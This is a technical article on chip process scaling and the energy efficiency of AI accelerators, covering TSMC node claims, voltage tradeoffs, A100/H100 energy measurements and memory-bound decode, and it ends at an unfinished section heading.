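In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. Suppose every length and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34. The smaller transistor is faster, so the clock can run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then draws 0.34 × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old power and takes up 0.49 of its old area. Power per square millimetre stays the same, so a chip of a given size gets twice the transistors and a 43% faster clock with no extra power.

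Dennard scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s. A transistor conducts well only when the supply voltage is well above its threshold voltage, so lowering the supply meant lowering the threshold too. Leakage rises roughly tenfold for each 0.1 V cut from the threshold, and it eventually became too large to ignore. Supply voltages fell from 5 V to about 1.2 V in the fifteen years or so before that point, but only to about 0.7 V in the two decades since. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (Jokic, Azarkhish and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the end of Dennard scaling to leakage.

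If the voltage does not change, the same 0.7 shrink cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 of its old value. Power per square millimetre then rises to 0.7/0.49 = 1.43 times its old value at an unchanged clock, or roughly doubles from the old value if the designer also uses the faster clock.

This did not show up in finished chips for a while. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers 4,031 processors released since 2000. Among GPUs made by TSMC, power per square millimetre stayed roughly level until the 7 nm node, where it jumped (the 7 nm data covers only eight products). But cooling limited flagship GPUs to about 300 W for most of the 2010s, and designers stayed under that limit by switching off idle circuits and adjusting voltage and clock to the load. The level power density is therefore weak evidence that Dennard scaling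 lasted until 7 nm.

The change in power per square millimetre of logic is the gain in logic density multiplied by the fraction of power still needed at the same speed. From N7 to N5 it is 1.52 × 0.70 = 1.06, and from N5 to N3E it is 1.56 × 0.66 = 1.03, so power per square millimetre rose slightly at both steps. From N3E to N2P it is 1.2 × 0.64 = 0.77, so on TSMC's figures a block of logic that keeps its clock rate runs cooler on the new node.

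Rated power has risen much faster than these products suggest, because designers use part of each gain for speed. Including the power of the memory beside the logic die, the A100 draws 0.48 W per square millimetre of logic die and the H100 draws 0.86 W. If designers used the full claimed speed gain at every node, power per transistor would stay constant and power per square millimetre would rise as fast as density.

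### Two points on one curve

A circuit has a curve of power against speed on each process, and a new process moves the whole curve. The foundry reports the distance between the old and new curves in two ways, as 18% more speed at the same power and as 36% less power at the same speed. A chip can run at only one point on the new curve at a time, so it cannot get both gains in full.

At the same speed, N2P does the same work with 0.64 times the power, which gives 1/0.64 = 1.56 times the performance per watt. At the same power, it does 1.18 times the work, which gives 1.18 times the performance per watt. These gains are alternatives, and a common mistake is to combine them and expect a chip that is 18% faster and also draws 36% less power. That chip would have 1.18/0.64 = 1.84 times the performance per watt, which TSMC has not claimed.

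The two claims also show how steeply power rises with speed. On N2P, going from the old speed to 1.18 times that speed raises power from 0.64 to 1 times the old power. If power is proportional to speed raised to an exponent *n*, then 1.18ⁿ = 1/0.64 and *n* is 2.7. That is close to the textbook value of 3, which follows from V²f if voltage has to rise in step with the clock. The same formula can be used to estimate power at speeds in between. For example, a chip that runs 10% faster than before needs 0.64 × 1.1^2.7 = 0.83 of the old power and is 1.33 times as efficient.

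Accelerators are usually limited in both area and power, since the die is near the reticle limit and the package has a fixed power rating. An all-logic die on N2P holds 1.2 times as many transistors, which together draw 0.77 times the old power at the old clock. The spare power allows a clock about 10% faster, because 1.10^2.7 is 1.3, or 1/0.77. Throughput is therefore 1.2 × 1.10 = 1.32 times the old figure in the same area and at the same power.

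The same calculation gives about 1.48 for N7 to N5 and 1.54 for N5 to N3E. N2P saves the most power of the three but gives the smallest gain to a die already at its maximum size, because it adds so few transistors. A designer with area to spare would gain more from N2P, up to the full 1.56.

### Chaining the claims from N7 to N2P

Claimed efficiency gains can be multiplied across successive nodes if each is measured against the new process in the previous claim. The table gives the official figures.

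| Process | Baseline | Faster at the same power | Less power at the same speed | Efficiency gain at the same speed | Total since N7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 15–18% | about 30% | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| N4P | N5 | 11% | 18–22% | 1.22–1.28 | 1.74–1.83 |
| N3E | N5 | 18% | 34% | 1.52 | 2.16 |
| N2P | N3E | 18% | 36% | 1.56 | 3.38 |

The N5 row uses TSMC's figures for a typical major node, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*. For N4P, TSMC (2021) promised a "22% improvement in power efficiency" over N5. Read literally, that means 1.22 times the work per joule, but if TSMC meant 22% less power, it means 1.28 times, so the table gives both.

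TSMC measures N3E against the original N5, not N4P, so multiplying all four rows counts N4P's gain twice and gives 4.1 instead of 3.4. Moving from N4P to N3E multiplies efficiency by only 1.18 to 1.24, much less than the 1.52 advertised over N5. The difference matters for Nvidia, whose Blackwell chips use an improved 5 nm-family process rather than the original N5.

The 3 nm family is the most confusing. The first version, N3 (also called N3B), offered 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power than N5. WikiChip Fuse's *N3E Replaces N3; Comes In Many Flavors* describes it as a one-off that TSMC replaced with N3E, a separate process with its own comparison to N5. N3P is a slight optical shrink of N3E, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* lists 5–10% less power for N3P than for N3E. "3 nm over 5 nm" can therefore mean anything from 1.33 times the efficiency (the low end for N3B) to 1.68 times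 (the high end for N3P).

Nvidia's Rubin uses N3P, so its successors shouldn't get credit for the full gain over N3E. At the same speed, N2P uses between 0.64/0.95 and 0.64/0.90 of N3P's power. That multiplies performance per watt by 1.41 to 1.48, compared with the 1.56 implied by the official claim for N2P over N3E. TSMC claims a further 15–20% power saving for A16, the process Nvidia plans to use for Feynman in 2028, which would bring the total gain from Rubin's process to Feynman's to between 1.65 and 1.86 times.

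Foundries also revise their claims as a process matures. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gave N3E's power saving as 32%, but later tables give 34%. AnandTech listed N2P at 15–20% more speed or 30–40% less power before TSMC settled on 18% and 36%. An estimate from an early range can be off by a tenth or more even if the arithmetic is right.

In a slide reproduced by Tom's Hardware, TSMC compares N7, from 2018, with A14, due in 2028, and claims 1.83 times the speed at the same power or 4.2 times the power efficiency. The slide includes N5, N3E and N2 as intermediate steps but leaves out N3B, N3P and N2P. AnandTech lists N2 at 25–30% less power than N3E, and the slide puts A14 at 27% less than N2. Converting these reductions to efficiency gains and multiplying them by the 2.16 for N7 to N3E gives between 3.95 and 4.24, so TSMC's total of 4.2 agrees with its claims for the individual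 steps.

The 4.2 times figure assumes the same speed and the 1.83 times figure the same power, so again no chip gets both. A 4.2-fold gain over ten years is about 15% a year, or a doubling every 4.8 years. Gains used to come faster. TSMC claims a 55% power saving for N7 over N16, which is 2.2 times the efficiency in a single step. On the same slide, TSMC credits automated layout tools and a better arrangement of the wiring with a 7% power saving, about as much as the minor step from N3E to N3P offers. Tom's Hardware cautions that not every design can gain that much.

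### The operating point and Nvidia's 5 nm test chip

All these claims compare two processes under roughly matched conditions. For instance, WikiChip Fuse gives the N3 figures at a nominal 0.75 V. A designer can run the finished chip at a different voltage, which can easily change its efficiency more than moving to a new node would.

A transistor switches faster the further its supply voltage is above its threshold voltage, so raising the supply voltage allows a higher clock rate but uses more energy per operation. Near the threshold, the clock rate drops sharply. Nvidia measured this tradeoff across the whole voltage range on an experimental accelerator that TSMC made on a 5 nm process. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) describes the chip, which has an area of 0.153 mm² and does 1,024 four-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. The table gives speed in TOPS, trillions of operations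 per second.

| | Lowest voltage | Highest voltage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.46 V | 1.05 V | 2.3 |
| Clock rate | 152 MHz | 1,760 MHz | 11.6 |
| Peak speed | 0.31 TOPS | 3.6 TOPS | 11.6 |
| Efficiency | 95.6 TOPS/W | about 17 TOPS/W | 1/5.6 |
| Power | 3.3 mW | about 210 mW | 65 |

*A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) reports the 95.6 TOPS/W, measured on a test layer where half of the input values were zeros, which reduces the energy needed. The 17 is the bottom of the range in the title of an earlier paper on the chip, *A 17–95.6 TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator*. It is almost certainly the efficiency at 1.05 V, since the V² rule predicts 95.6 × (0.46/1.05)² = 18 TOPS/W there. The speed at the lowest voltage and both power figures are calculated from the other figures.

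This chip's efficiency changes by 5.6 times across its operating range, more than TSMC claims for the ten years from N7 to A14. Nobody would run a data-centre chip at the slow end, 152 MHz, because matching the fast end's throughput would take 11.6 times the silicon. But much smaller voltage changes also matter. Lowering the voltage by 16%, for example from 0.75 to 0.63 V, saves 30% of the switching energy, as much as a typical new node does. At its nominal 0.67 V, the test chip reached 38.7 TOPS/W on BERT-Base, a small language model, more than double its efficiency at full voltage.

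Comparing chips at different voltages can make an older process look more efficient than a newer one. PC Watch reports that an earlier Nvidia test chip, made on a 16 nm process, ran from 161 MHz at 0.41 V to 2,001 MHz at 1.2 V. Its energy per 8-bit operation ranged from 0.105 to 1.04 picojoules, so its best efficiency was 9.5 TOPS/W. The 5 nm chip reached 39.1 TOPS/W in its 8-bit format at 0.46 V. If its 8-bit efficiency falls with voltage as steeply as its 4-bit efficiency does, it would reach only about 7 TOPS/W at its fastest, at 1.05 V, which is less than the 16 nm chip reached at its slowest, on a process two full nodes older.

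A related mistake is to combine the peak speed and peak efficiency in a published chip table. These tables tend to list the two side by side, although speed is measured at the highest voltage and efficiency at the lowest. Dividing the test chip's 3.6 TOPS by its 95.6 TOPS/W gives 38 mW, but the chip draws more than five times that at full speed.

Dally puts the practical floor for supply voltage at about 0.5 V, where an operation takes half the energy it does at 0.7 V and a quarter of what it does at 1.0 V. Below that, the chip is so slow that leakage, or the cost of the extra silicon, becomes excessive. The V² rule also overstates the savings as voltage falls. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports on an accelerator with a nominal voltage of 0.7 V. Its efficiency rose to 1.5 times its 0.7 V level at 0.5 V and 2.0 times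 at 0.4 V, where V² predicts 2.0 and 3.1. Power fell from 254 mW to about 90 and then 20, mostly because the clock was slower. The power and efficiency figures together imply that throughput dropped to about 53% and then 16% of its 0.7 V level. Using extra silicon to run at a lower voltage is still one of the best options for a designer who can't get a newer process.

### Nanosheets, backside power and A16

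N2P's large power saving, despite its small gain in density, probably owes a lot to the switch from FinFETs to nanosheet transistors. TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* argues that the FinFET had reached its limits by the 3 nm generation. Manufacturers had kept up the current by making the fins taller, but could not make them much taller still. They also could not shorten the gate without losing control of the channel, and some transistors were already down to a single fin. A nanosheet's tighter control of the channel lets the manufacturer either reduce leakage or lower the threshold voltage and with it the supply voltage. Lowering the supply voltage is especially effective because switching energy, CV², depends on its square.

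Delivering power to the transistors has itself become a problem. A chip that draws 700 W at 0.75 V needs a current of 933 amperes, and on an ordinary process all of it reaches the transistors through the same network of fine wires that carries the signals. Some voltage is lost on the way, an effect called IR drop because the loss is current (I) times resistance (R). At 933 amperes, a resistance of 40 millionths of an ohm loses 0.037 V, or 5% of the supply voltage. The designer then has to raise the supply voltage by about 5% to keep the transistors at full speed, which increases power by about 10%.

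A16's backside power lines are meant to reduce this loss. According to 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, vertical contacts feed each transistor's source and drain directly from behind, while the gate structure and cell sizes on the front stay almost the same as N2P's. Customers can therefore move a design from N2P to A16 without redoing most of it. TSMC claims that A16 offers 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power than N2P, and up to 1.10 times the chip density. The power saving is equivalent to 1.18 to 1.25 times the efficiency.

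These gains may differ on an accelerator. TSMC's A16 paper was presented at the VLSI Symposium, a chip conference, with a comparison of density and speed "benchmarked on an ARM core". An ARM core is a small block of logic with short wires, while an accelerator also uses power for memory, links to other chips and moving data across a die some 28 mm wide. If 60% of its power goes to circuits that get N2P's full 36% saving and the rest doesn't improve, total power falls to 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 = 0.78 of its N3E level, and performance per watt is 1.28 times that of N3E instead of 1.56 times. A16's backside power may be an exception, because a large, hot chip loses more voltage in its wiring than a small core does. An accelerator could therefore gain more from A16 than the ARM benchmark suggests, but that is a guess until someone measures one.

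A16 also compares well on power with A14, the denser node that follows it. A14, which keeps its power wires on the front, uses 27–30% less power than N2. A16 uses 15–20% less than N2P, which itself uses 5–10% less than N2, so A16 uses 19–28% less than N2. An accelerator designer therefore gives up little efficiency by choosing A16 over A14. In April 2026 TSMC announced A12, a version of A14 with backside power, for 2029.

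A16 was not yet in volume production in early December 2026, and TSMC expected to start around the turn of the year. In August, 황 and 李, in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, both citing Taiwanese newspapers, reported that TSMC had validated the process and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, still described A16 as a target that had brought in no revenue, while Intel was already shipping backside power on 18A.

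## Allowing for the parts of a chip that a new process barely improves

A foundry's quoted power saving applies to logic, so an accelerator that also uses energy for memory, long wires and links saves less than that figure. How much less depends on the program the chip is running.

### Energy per operation at 45 nm and 7 nm

Most estimates start from a table for a 45 nm process that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014 and Dally reproduces. It lists energies in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that does a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each draws 1 W.

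| Operation at 45 nm | Energy |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 pJ |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 pJ |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 pJ |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 pJ |
| Reading 32 bits from a small (8 KB) SRAM | 5 pJ |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 pJ |

An FP16 multiply-accumulate takes 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 pJ. Fetching one of its 16-bit inputs from DRAM takes 320 pJ, more than 200 times as much. Even reading from the small SRAM takes 2.5 pJ per input, so a multiplier that fetched two new inputs from it for every operation would use over three times as much energy on reading as on arithmetic.

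A programmable chip also has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its operands. Dally puts this overhead at 30 pJ per instruction at 45 nm. It would take 95% of the energy of an instruction that does a single FP16 multiply-accumulate. Nvidia's GPUs therefore have instructions that multiply two small matrices. One of them uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, which reduces the overhead to 21% of the total.

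McLellan (2021) reports in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* that Google engineers updated Horowitz's energy figures to 7 nm and found an average gain of 2.6 times. SRAM improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, and the energy needed to send a signal a given distance along a wire fell by less than half. DRAM access improved the most, by 6.3 times, but that came from packaging the memory beside the processor as HBM. Jouppi (2024) said in the talk *ML* that computation in Google's accelerators used about a third as much energy as in 2014, while SRAM used about the same.

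A new node barely reduces the energy needed to send a signal a given distance, because a wire's capacitance per millimetre hardly changes. Designers also keep accelerator dies near the reticle limit, so a signal that crosses the die travels as far on N3 as on N7. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 pJ and an FP16 operation about 0.15 pJ. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about as much energy as 64 FP16 operations.

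SRAM has a similar problem. Dally (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Hardware* that most of the energy of a memory access goes into moving the bits from the cells to where the chip needs them. Dally estimates that signalling with smaller voltage swings could cut wire energy to a quarter, but this is a change in circuit design and would help on an old process too.

### Measured energies on the A100 and H100

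Antepara and colleagues measured the energy of individual operations on Nvidia GPUs by running small test programs. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined the A100 results with a separate figure for the links between GPUs. To predict the energy a language model uses, they multiplied the number of each kind of operation by its energy, then added the chip's idle power multiplied by the running time. On A100s, the predictions were within 3 to 7% of the measured energy on average.

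| Operation on the A100 (7 nm) | Energy | Equivalent in FP16 matrix operations |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
| One FP16 operation in a vector unit | 13.0 pJ | 19 |
| Moving a byte to or from SRAM inside a core | 12.7 pJ | 18 |
| Moving a byte to or from the shared cache | 37.7 pJ | 54 |
| Moving a byte to or from HBM | 104.9 pJ | 150 |
| Sending a byte to another GPU | 64 pJ | 91 |

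The A100 uses 1.4 pJ for an FP16 multiply-accumulate, hardly less than Horowitz's 1.5 pJ at 45 nm. Horowitz counted only the adder and multiplier, whereas a measurement on a working GPU probably also includes registers, clocks and control. Comparing the two figures directly would therefore wrongly suggest that several generations of process improvement had barely reduced the energy of arithmetic.

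*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) lists Antepara's figures for the H100 as 0.52 pJ per FP16 matrix operation and 11.68 pJ per bit from HBM, compared with 0.70 and 13.11 pJ for the A100. The H100 therefore uses 0.74 times as much energy as the A100 for arithmetic and 0.89 times as much for memory. The arithmetic ratio is close to the ratio of 0.70 that TSMC claims for logic from N7 to N5. Nvidia also changed the design and moved to a newer generation of HBM, so neither ratio shows the effect of the process alone.

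A new node does reduce part of the energy needed to access HBM, because some of that energy is used by circuits on the GPU itself. Karfakis and colleagues attribute 8.5 of the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit to those circuits and 4.6 to the memory and its link.

These measurements also help explain the two chips' rated efficiency. At peak speed, matrix operations would take about 218 W of the A100's 400 W and 514 W of the H100's 700 W. That leaves roughly 185 W in each chip for memory, links, leakage and everything else. The H100 performs 3.2 times as many operations with about the same remaining power, so its rated efficiency is 1.8 times the A100's even though the energy per matrix operation fell by only 26%.

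### The energy-share formula

To estimate the effect of a new process on a whole chip, split the chip's energy use into parts and find out how much each part improves:

new energy ÷ old energy = Σ (share of old energy × improvement ratio)

The improvement ratio is the energy a part uses on the new process divided by what it used on the old one for the same work. Suppose, for illustration, that logic uses 50% of the old chip's energy, SRAM 20%, and HBM and links 30%, with ratios of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. The new chip then uses 0.30 + 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.77 times the old energy, so it does 1.30 times as much work per joule. Logic alone does 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much.

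The shares have to be recalculated after every node. In the example, logic falls from 50% to 39% of the energy, and HBM and links rise from 30% to 39%. A second node with the same improvement ratios then gives a gain of only 1.23 times.

The shares also depend on the program, as measurements of the A100 and H100 show. If we count only the energy used for matrix arithmetic and HBM traffic, a program that does 1,000 FP16 operations per byte moved spends 87% of its energy on arithmetic on the A100. The H100 does the same work with 0.76 times the energy, a 1.31-fold gain in efficiency. A program that does 32 operations per byte spends 82% of its energy on memory on the A100, and the H100 needs 0.87 times as much energy to run it, a 1.16-fold gain.

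In Rubin, a newer chip, the two compute dies draw 73% of the package's design power, according to *AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). TSMC's claims imply that logic on A16, the process planned for Nvidia's Feynman, does 1.65 to 1.86 times as much work per joule as on Rubin's N3P. If the parts that draw the other 27% of the power don't improve, the whole package does 1.40 to 1.51 times as much work per joule. Even that estimate is generous, because it counts the compute dies' SRAM and long wires as logic. Newer HBM could raise the figure, but that gain wouldn't come from A16.

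The most common error is to apply the foundry's figure to the whole package, which would overstate the gain in the Rubin example by about a fifth.

### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

Energy limits speed only when data reaches a chip's arithmetic units fast enough to keep them busy. A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, called decode. For each token in decode, it rereads its parameters and the KV cache, a record of every earlier token, which it uses to relate the new token to those before it.

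Memory bandwidth limits a program's speed if the program does few operations for each byte it reads, and arithmetic speed limits it if the program does many. The break-even point is the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates a break-even point of 214 operations per byte for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 835 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format and 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

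The standard H100, with 989 TFLOPS and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, breaks even at 295 operations per byte. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 GB in FP16. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion. Ganti and Xu (2026), in *From LLM to Silicon*, put the model's KV cache at 128 KB per token of context, so a user with 2,048 tokens of context has a cache of 0.27 GB. Relating a new token to that context adds about a billion operations.

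| Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 | Data read per pass | Operations per byte | Limit at peak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,048-token prompt | 16 GB | about 2,100 | arithmetic: 34 ms |
| Decode, one user | 16.3 GB | about 1 | memory: 206 tokens/s |
| Decode, 230 users at once | 78 GB | about 50 | memory: 43 tokens/s each |

The last row shows close to the maximum number of users that fit in the H100's 80 GB of memory. Together they get about 9,900 tokens a second, roughly a sixth of what the arithmetic units could produce at their peak. Memory limits how much grouping requests can help, because each user adds a separate KV cache. Longer contexts make the caches larger, so fewer users fit.

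The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth in newer chips is even further from what decode needs. Yu and colleagues calculate that Rubin can do 795 operations for each byte of memory bandwidth, while attention, the step that reads the KV cache, needs only 32 in the Qwen3 model in FP8. The H100 can do about 590 operations per byte in FP8. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that reasoning models, which generate many intermediate tokens before they answer, shift more of the work from prefill to decode.

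In prefill, a chip at its power limit can therefore use the energy saving from a better logic node to run faster, and the energy-share formula gives a good estimate of the gain. When a decode pass is waiting for memory, extra arithmetic units don't make it faster, but the node still saves energy because the chip continues to draw a lot of power. Yu and colleagues profiled an H100 running attention with a long context, one request at a time. It used less than 5% of its peak arithmetic but drew 693 W, almost its full 700 W rating. Leakage and other static power took 125 W, HBM a little under 200 W and the shared cache 130 W. The on-chip network and control circuits used most of the rest.

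Suppose Nvidia moved this chip from the 5 nm family to N3E and kept the same memory. TSMC claims that logic would use 0.66 times as much energy, which is optimistic for the network because much of its energy goes into wires. Assuming ratios of 0.85 for the cache and 1.0 for the HBM, the chip would do 1.17 times as much work per joule if static power stayed the same, and 1.26 times as much if static power fell by the same proportion as logic energy, but the user would see no extra speed in either case. Applying the logic ratio to the whole chip would give 1.52 times as much work per joule.

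Karfakis and colleagues simulated DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, generating tokens on 144 GPUs. Doubling the GPUs' arithmetic speed saved at most 6% of the energy if the operator kept the same settings. When the simulation could also choose new batch sizes and a new way to divide the model among the GPUs, the saving rose to 31%, more than the 26% from doubling memory bandwidth. Faster arithmetic let each GPU serve more users at once while still giving each user at least 15 tokens a second, so more users shared each reading of the parameters. A new node can therefore help decode, but only if the operator changes how the system runs.

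Published splits of energy between arithmetic and memory need checking before they go into the formula. For a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out, Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that computation takes most of the energy at most model sizes. Their energy model counts six operations per parameter for each token, which is the usual figure for training, but generating text needs two. It also assumes that a 24-billion-parameter model reads just a tenth of its parameters from HBM over the whole request. Decode reads every parameter once per token, so this would be true only if about 5,000 requests shared each read. The estimated totals come within 27% of measured values, but the researchers fitted their energy model to those measurements, so the match is weak evidence for the split.

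### Decode benchmarks and what they measure

Decode speed follows memory bandwidth so closely that it is poor evidence about a process node. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 3.35, so its maximum decode speed is 1.43 times as high on the same node. Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same compute die, as Epoch AI notes, but have memory bandwidths of 1.6 and 4 TB/s, so the version with faster memory can decode up to 2.5 times as fast.

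Comparisons across nodes go wrong in the same way. The A100 has up to 2.04 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so a test limited by memory bandwidth would show the H100 as 1.64 times as fast, while one limited by FP16 arithmetic would show it as up to 3.2 times as fast. Neither ratio measures the gain from 7 nm to 4 nm. Nvidia's B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 950DT, but its process is only about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3, so anyone who inferred the process gap from decode speed would greatly overstate it.

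A simple way to check whether memory limits the speed is to lower the clock rate of the arithmetic units without changing the memory. If the token rate hardly changes, memory is the limit. Comparing two chips of the same generation does not always isolate the effect of memory. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compares an H100 rated at 700 W with an H200 rated at 600 W, in servers with different processors, so the results also reflect the power limits and the servers.

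### HBM base dies on logic processes

Packaging affects the energy needed to reach memory more than the compute die's process does. For the same bandwidth, Karfakis and colleagues put that energy at 13.1 pJ per bit for HBM beside the A100's die, 18.5 for GDDR7 on the circuit board and 24.0 for cheaper LPDDR5X reached through a switch. In their simulations of a large model serving each user more than 20 tokens a second, HBM delivered 12 to 15% more tokens per joule than GDDR7.

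Memory is starting to benefit from logic processes too. Every HBM stack sits on a base die, whose circuits connect the DRAM layers to the processor. Yu and colleagues say the base dies of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, are made on logic processes of 5 nm or better, though the node differs between suppliers. An earlier proposal for adding computation to the base die assumed a process of about 28 nm.

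A better base die would probably save only a modest amount of energy directly. The base die uses part of the 4.6 pJ per bit that goes to the A100's memory and link, and improving it doesn't improve the DRAM cells above it. If a better base die cut the 4.6 pJ by a quarter, the total energy of an HBM access would fall from 13.1 to about 12 pJ per bit, or 9%.

The larger opportunity is to compute inside the base die. Yu and colleagues, who include engineers from Nvidia and Samsung, propose a chip with no separate compute dies, only 16 HBM stacks with small arithmetic units in the base die of each. In their simulations, it runs attention with 15.5 times lower latency than an H100 and uses 6.9 times less energy. Much of that advantage comes from having 16 new stacks where the H100 has five older ones. The design also leaves out the large shared cache. At a batch size of 16, the H100 found the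 data it needed there about 13% of the time, and less than 1% of the time with longer sequences. DRAM makes errors when it gets too hot, so the base die beneath it has a very tight power budget. A node that uses less energy per operation therefore helps more there than on a compute die with its own cooling.

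## Separating process from design in real chips

A new accelerator usually introduces a new process, a new design and new software at once, and the maker's headline gain covers all three. One way to separate process from design is to estimate the process's share of the gain from the foundry's figures and credit the rest to design. The other is to compare two chips that share a design or a process. Both methods fail if the figures for the two chips do not measure the same thing.

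### Rules for a fair comparison

Both chips' figures must use the same number format, and both must be dense or both sparse. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles their speed. Nvidia quotes this sparse figure beside the dense one. Dally lists the A100 at 312 TFLOPS dense and 624 sparse in FP16. The H100 reaches 989 dense and 1,979 sparse. Comparing the H100's sparse figure with the A100's dense one makes a 3.2-fold gain look like 6.3-fold. Comparing the H100's FP8 peak with the A100's FP16 peak gives the same wrong answer, and making both mistakes gives 12.7-fold.

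The sparse figures also describe a speed that few users ever saw. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that nobody used the A100's sparsity feature, because it meant pruning the model and training it again. Mixing number formats distorts long-run trends too. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that estimates that switch from FP16 to lower-precision formats, down to FP4, show nearly twice as much progress for Nvidia as estimates that use a single format.

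Power figures must cover the same equipment to be comparable. When the cloud company CoreWeave tested Nvidia's Rubin, it counted the GPUs that read prompts as well as those that generate answers. SemiAnalysis's benchmark, InferenceX, normally divides by the power of the generating GPUs alone, so Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their own results before comparing them with CoreWeave's. Differences in memory can also distort comparisons. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s Ampere & Process Technology* compares two Nvidia graphics cards, the RTX 3070 and 3070 Ti, which use the same process and differ mainly in the Ti's faster memory. The Ti's rated power is 70 W higher.

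A fair comparison also needs the same workload and software version. *PICNIC* (2025), a proposal for a chip with optical links, lists the A100 at 78 tokens a second and 200 W and the H100 at 274 tokens a second and 280 W, which makes the H100 3.5 times as fast and 2.5 times as efficient. But the H100 has only 3.2 times the A100's dense FP16 throughput and 1.64 times its memory bandwidth, so the two tests probably differed in format, batch size or software. The efficiency ratio therefore can't be used to estimate how much the process contributed.

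### From the A100 to the H100

Peak speed is the number of cores, times the operations each core does per clock cycle, times the clock rate. For the two Nvidia chips, in dense FP16, the factors are:

| | A100 (N7) | H100 (4N) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active cores | 108 | 132 | 1.22 |
| Operations per core per cycle | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2.00 |
| Clock rate | 1.41 GHz | 1.83 GHz | 1.30 |
| Peak speed | 312 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 3.17 |
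| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |
| Performance per watt | 0.78 TFLOPS/W | 1.41 TFLOPS/W | 1.81 |

The H100 has 1.48 times as many transistors as the A100. TSMC claims that N5 gives 15–18% more speed or about 30% less power, so at the A100's clock rate the H100's transistors would need 1.03 times the A100's power in total. The H100's power budget is 1.75 times the A100's, which leaves room for a faster clock. TSMC's figures imply that power rises with speed raised to an exponent between 2.2 and 2.6, so the spare power allows a clock 1.23 to 1.28 times as fast. Multiplying that by the increase in transistors gives a predicted speed of 1.8 to 1.9 times the A100's from the process and the larger power budget. The actual ratio is 3.17, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for design.

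The H100's clock rate is 1.30 times the A100's, close to the prediction. Almost all of the design factor comes from the matrix units. The H100 does 2.44 times as many operations per cycle with 1.48 times the transistors, or 1.65 times as many operations per cycle per transistor.

Performance per watt is harder to divide between process and design. At the same speed, N5 is 1.43 times as efficient as N7, which would leave 1.81/1.43 = 1.27 for design. But Nvidia also raised the clock speed by 30%. If that came entirely from a higher voltage, it would cancel roughly all of N5's efficiency gain, and design would have to account for about all of the 1.81. TSMC has published no figures for 4N. If it were as good as the later N4P, the process alone could in theory give 1.74 to 1.83, leaving little or nothing for design.

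The measured energies rule out that last case. The H100 uses 0.74 times the A100's energy for each FP16 matrix operation, whereas N4P's figures would predict about 0.56. Dividing rated power by peak speed gives 1.28 pJ per operation for the A100 and 0.71 pJ for the H100, a saving of 0.57 pJ. Of that, 0.18 pJ comes from matrix arithmetic that uses less energy. The H100 saves the other 0.39 pJ by spreading the roughly 185 W that each chip uses for everything else over more operations.

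About a third of the saving therefore comes from arithmetic that uses less energy, which is the most direct effect of a new process. The process contributed somewhat more than that, because its density made room for some of the extra matrix units and it helped keep the other 185 W steady.

### One design on two processes

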